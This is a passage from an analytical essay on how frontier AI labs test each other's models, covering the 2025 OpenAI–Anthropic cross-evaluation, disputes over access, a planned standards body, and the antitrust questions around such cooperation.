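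Automatic grading also caused problems in one jailbreak test, where Claude appeared weaker than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the grader's mistakes. The two models then performed about equally well. OpenAI could make the correction because its staff could read the answers. If the test had run in an enclave that released only grades, they would probably have missed the mistakes and reported a weakness that Claude didn't have.

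Neither lab had to expose much. OpenAI's prompts passed through Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI later published several of them with Claude's reasoning. OpenAI was presumably willing to give up those prompts, whereas lab B wants to reuse its test set.

### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude in early August 2025, after the joint tests but before the labs published the results. According to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched.

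Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes an exception that allows training if Anthropic expressly approves it. OpenAI said AI companies routinely test one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but left it somewhat unclear how the restrictions would affect that work.

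Both sides had a point, because the same comparison can serve both safety and competition. If OpenAI asks Claude and GPT-5 the same questions about self-harm, it may discover a dangerous answer, and it also learns how to make GPT-5 the better product. Anthropic's servers would receive identical requests whichever purpose OpenAI had. Because OpenAI used Claude through the API, Anthropic could cut off access immediately without proving a breach in court, but it could not see what OpenAI did with the answers.

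Anthropic also decided alone that OpenAI had broken the terms. On a joint board, OpenAI would have had a say, although the two might have argued for months while the disputed use continued. A simpler remedy would be to give safety testers separate accounts with their own limits and named users, so that a dispute over commercial use would be less likely to interrupt a safety test.

The labs still published their joint results later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* calls the collaboration intriguing given the dispute. Two companies can evidently cooperate on one matter while accusing each other of misconduct on another, at least when the cooperation exposes little.

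### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry group, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. For example, if a lab discovers a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, it can warn those companies through the Forum.

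This agreement does not give members access to one another's models, so it needs few technical controls. B can describe the jailbreak without learning anything about A's weights or training, though the description reveals what B's researchers are looking for and perhaps a weakness in B's own model. The harder problem, as with testing effort, is that A cannot easily tell whether B has reported everything it knows.

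The Forum gives the labs a permanent body for passing on such warnings, without shares or profits to divide. This suits information that improves everyone's safety more when more companies have it, but it would not suit A's training methods, which lose their value to A as more companies get them.

### The deal that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned

Earlier in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a second round of tests, 华尔街见闻 reported. Each lab would have tested for vulnerabilities and possible dangers, with no deeper access than in 2025.

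Each side's promise not to keep the other's data was new, but neither could have confirmed the deletion without a way to inspect the other's systems.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies reached the contracting stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This secondhand account is weak evidence, although it fits The Information's headline that the two had "neared" a deal. Meanwhile, Elon Musk had proposed something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

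Fear of copying does not fully explain the failure. The proposed tests covered only commercial models, whose answers paying customers could already get, and the labs had carried out a similar exchange the year before. They could still have worried about relaxed safeguards or unusually large tests.

Ehsan suggests that legal liability may discourage such deals. If B warns A in writing about a fault and A releases the model anyway, people harmed by the fault can use the warning against A in court. Suppose the fault has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion lawsuit, and the warning raises A's chance of losing from 30% to 80%. A's expected cost rises from $6 million to $16 million. But if A can fix the fault for $1 million, the warning saves it money. The problem is therefore worst when A can't fix the fault before launch and is unwilling to delay.

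A joint venture would not remove this problem, because a court could order it to hand over its reports too. A legal requirement for outside testing would at least stop labs from avoiding warnings by refusing to be tested. Ehsan favours such a rule, but has no evidence that liability ended these negotiations.

### Plans for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a broader arrangement, in which an American organisation funded mostly by industry would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

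Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. 李 gives a fuller account of that report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments.

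The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources. The group had also not settled the membership rules. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

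The plan follows the example of FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine or expel a firm, most brokers must belong to it, and a federal agency supervises its work. Nobody has yet set out what powers the AI body would have. The labs originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without some legal power, the body might not be able to do much about a lab that rejected a bad finding and left.

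Its choice of leaders could give it some independence. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, among the possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the whole approach and thought companies and governments sometimes create institutions mainly to respond to public concern.

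By late November the labs were also proposing limits on their own development. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models, so that people have time to study it first. Another lab could in principle test the model during such a pause without further delaying its developer's research.

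OpenAI responded by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a common measure of capability based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. This might help the planned body decide which models to test. But a lab could report a false figure, so someone with grey-box access would have to check it.

### Is cross-testing legal?

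American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a contract for A and B to test each other's models, because it would not limit what either lab could sell.

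The terms could change that. If A needed B's approval to release a model, B could use a safety objection to hold back a competitor. An agreement to slow development would be riskier, since it would directly limit the products customers could buy. A and B could reduce the risk by exchanging findings but deciding separately what to do about them. Anthropic's delay was a decision about its own model, which is much easier to defend than an agreement between rivals.

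Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much legal protection they needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that the company did not need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as competitors that help each other with safety.

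The comparison with airlines works well for reports of faults. If one airline finds a dangerous part and tells the others, they can sell as many flights as before once repairs are done. The comparison works less well for an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Amodei had called for restraint across the industry, so the case for a waiver may be stronger for that proposal than for cross-testing.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The allegation is unproven and concerns the pace of development rather than testing, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about meetings between rivals. The suit probably came too late to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic dropped the testing deal they had negotiated earlier that year.

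Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a more limited exemption. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill would help A and B exchange many of their test results, but it would not obviously protect a joint decision to delay a model. The bill had become part of an annual defence bill, but its chances of passing before the end of 2026 looked slim.

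Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell the labs what the government would tolerate, and could change it as they learned more. But guidance would protect the labs less than an exemption would against lawsuits from subscribers, who can sue even when the government sees no problem.

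An exemption could stop such lawsuits, but it might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, but the concern about who writes the standards is fair. Three large labs could choose tests that smaller companies cannot afford.

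### Would a joint venture have an advantage?

A joint venture would get some legal protection, and A and B could qualify for it without setting up a company. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on joint research, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the ventures it covers. Its definition of a joint venture includes contracts for research and some kinds of testing. Majewski's 128 research ventures had registered under this law.

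Registration also limits damages for the conduct it covers to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the three times that loss that a successful antitrust plaintiff can normally recover. If subscribers proved a loss of $100 million, A and B would owe $100 million rather than $300 million. A and B would have to notify the authorities of their venture and its general aims, but not publish their test prompts.

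The Act does not protect exchanges of price and marketing information that the research does not reasonably require. It also does not protect most limits on a member's other research, except those needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets. A rule that keeps B's testers away from model training for a year might therefore qualify for protection, but a promise by both labs to slow all their research almost certainly would not.

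Competition authorities might review the creation of a separate company under merger law, especially if A and B transferred valuable staff or technology to it. The law also might not treat the owners' decisions as those of a single firm just because they made them through a joint board. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that football teams could still be making an agreement among competitors when they acted through a company they jointly owned.

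A 2004 amendment extended the limit on damages to qualifying standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, the planned standards body would have to follow procedures that are open and balance the interests involved. It might fail this test if the three labs wrote the rules by themselves. Bringing in smaller developers and outside experts would help it qualify and help address Gomez's complaint.

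Antitrust law therefore gives the labs reasons to be careful with any collaboration, and a joint company might attract somewhat more attention than a contract. But for a narrow testing project the difference looks small, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the labs have not formed a joint company.

### What the labs' choices can tell us

The arrangements have more in common than their different purposes suggest. Equity in the table means a stake in the testing arrangement itself.

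| Arrangement | Access to models | Technical controls | Contract | Joint body | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-evaluation | Released models, some safeguards relaxed | API; owner keeps the weights | Agreed exchange of tests | None | None |
| OpenAI's access after the August 2025 dispute | API for benchmarking and safety tests | Anthropic can withdraw access | Anthropic's terms of service | None | None |
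| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None | Few needed | Signed by all members | Non-profit forum | None |
| Abandoned 2026 deal | API for commercial models | API; owner keeps the weights | Binding, with a promise not to keep data | None | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Planned | None reported |

The labs tested each other's models through an API under a contract and did not need a joint company, which seems to support the idea that technical controls can substitute for shared ownership. Without the API, each lab would have had to send the other its weights or run the tests on its own models. Neither would likely have sent its weights on a promise alone.

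But the labs had built their APIs to sell access to customers, and the tests added little to what a rival could already learn. Sampson's threshold *h*\*, the level of danger at which a joint venture becomes cheaper than a contract, helps to show the difficulty. Let *h*₀ be the danger without a control and *h*₁ the danger with it. The control replaces a joint venture only if

*h*₁ < *h*\* < *h*₀.

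The labs' use of contracts suggests that *h*₁ was below *h*\*, but they might not have formed a joint venture at *h*₀. They might instead have done nothing together, as might the drug companies that used federated training.

The labs may have chosen this arrangement partly for speed. Each lab used its own tools with few changes, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. Setting up a company would have made little sense for a pilot that took about two months and covered models the labs would soon replace. Speed is a weaker explanation for the standards body, a joint organisation that the labs expect to be permanent and seem willing to pay for.

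Reluctance to share anything valuable is a better explanation. Neither lab offered the other an unreleased model, and the only confidential frontier-lab model known to have been tested in an enclave was Google's Flash-Lite, whose testers were not rivals. The labs may have avoided deeper access because they don't trust the controls, or because they think a rival's test is not worth the trouble, however good the controls are. Better enclaves would increase cross-testing only if the first reason is right.

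Existing shareholdings are weak evidence that a small equity stake is not enough to make rivals comfortable testing each other's models. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, and both Microsoft and Google have invested in Anthropic. If a small stake were enough, Google and Anthropic might have seemed the natural pair to test each other first. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out what OpenAI called the first such joint evaluation. But investors bought those stakes for other reasons, and a minority shareholding does not provide the shared staff or control of a joint venture.

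A test in which A had something substantial to lose would provide better evidence. If A let B examine the internals of an unreleased model in an enclave under a contract alone, low stakes would be a much less plausible explanation for A's choice. If A allowed this only through a company that both owned, the case that technical controls can substitute for shared ownership would look weaker.

The standards body may soon face a version of this choice. Its staff could test models through access that each lab controls, or the labs could entrust their models to a facility the body runs. The second option would not require equity, but the labs would have to rely on a joint organisation for the protection that APIs have so far provided.
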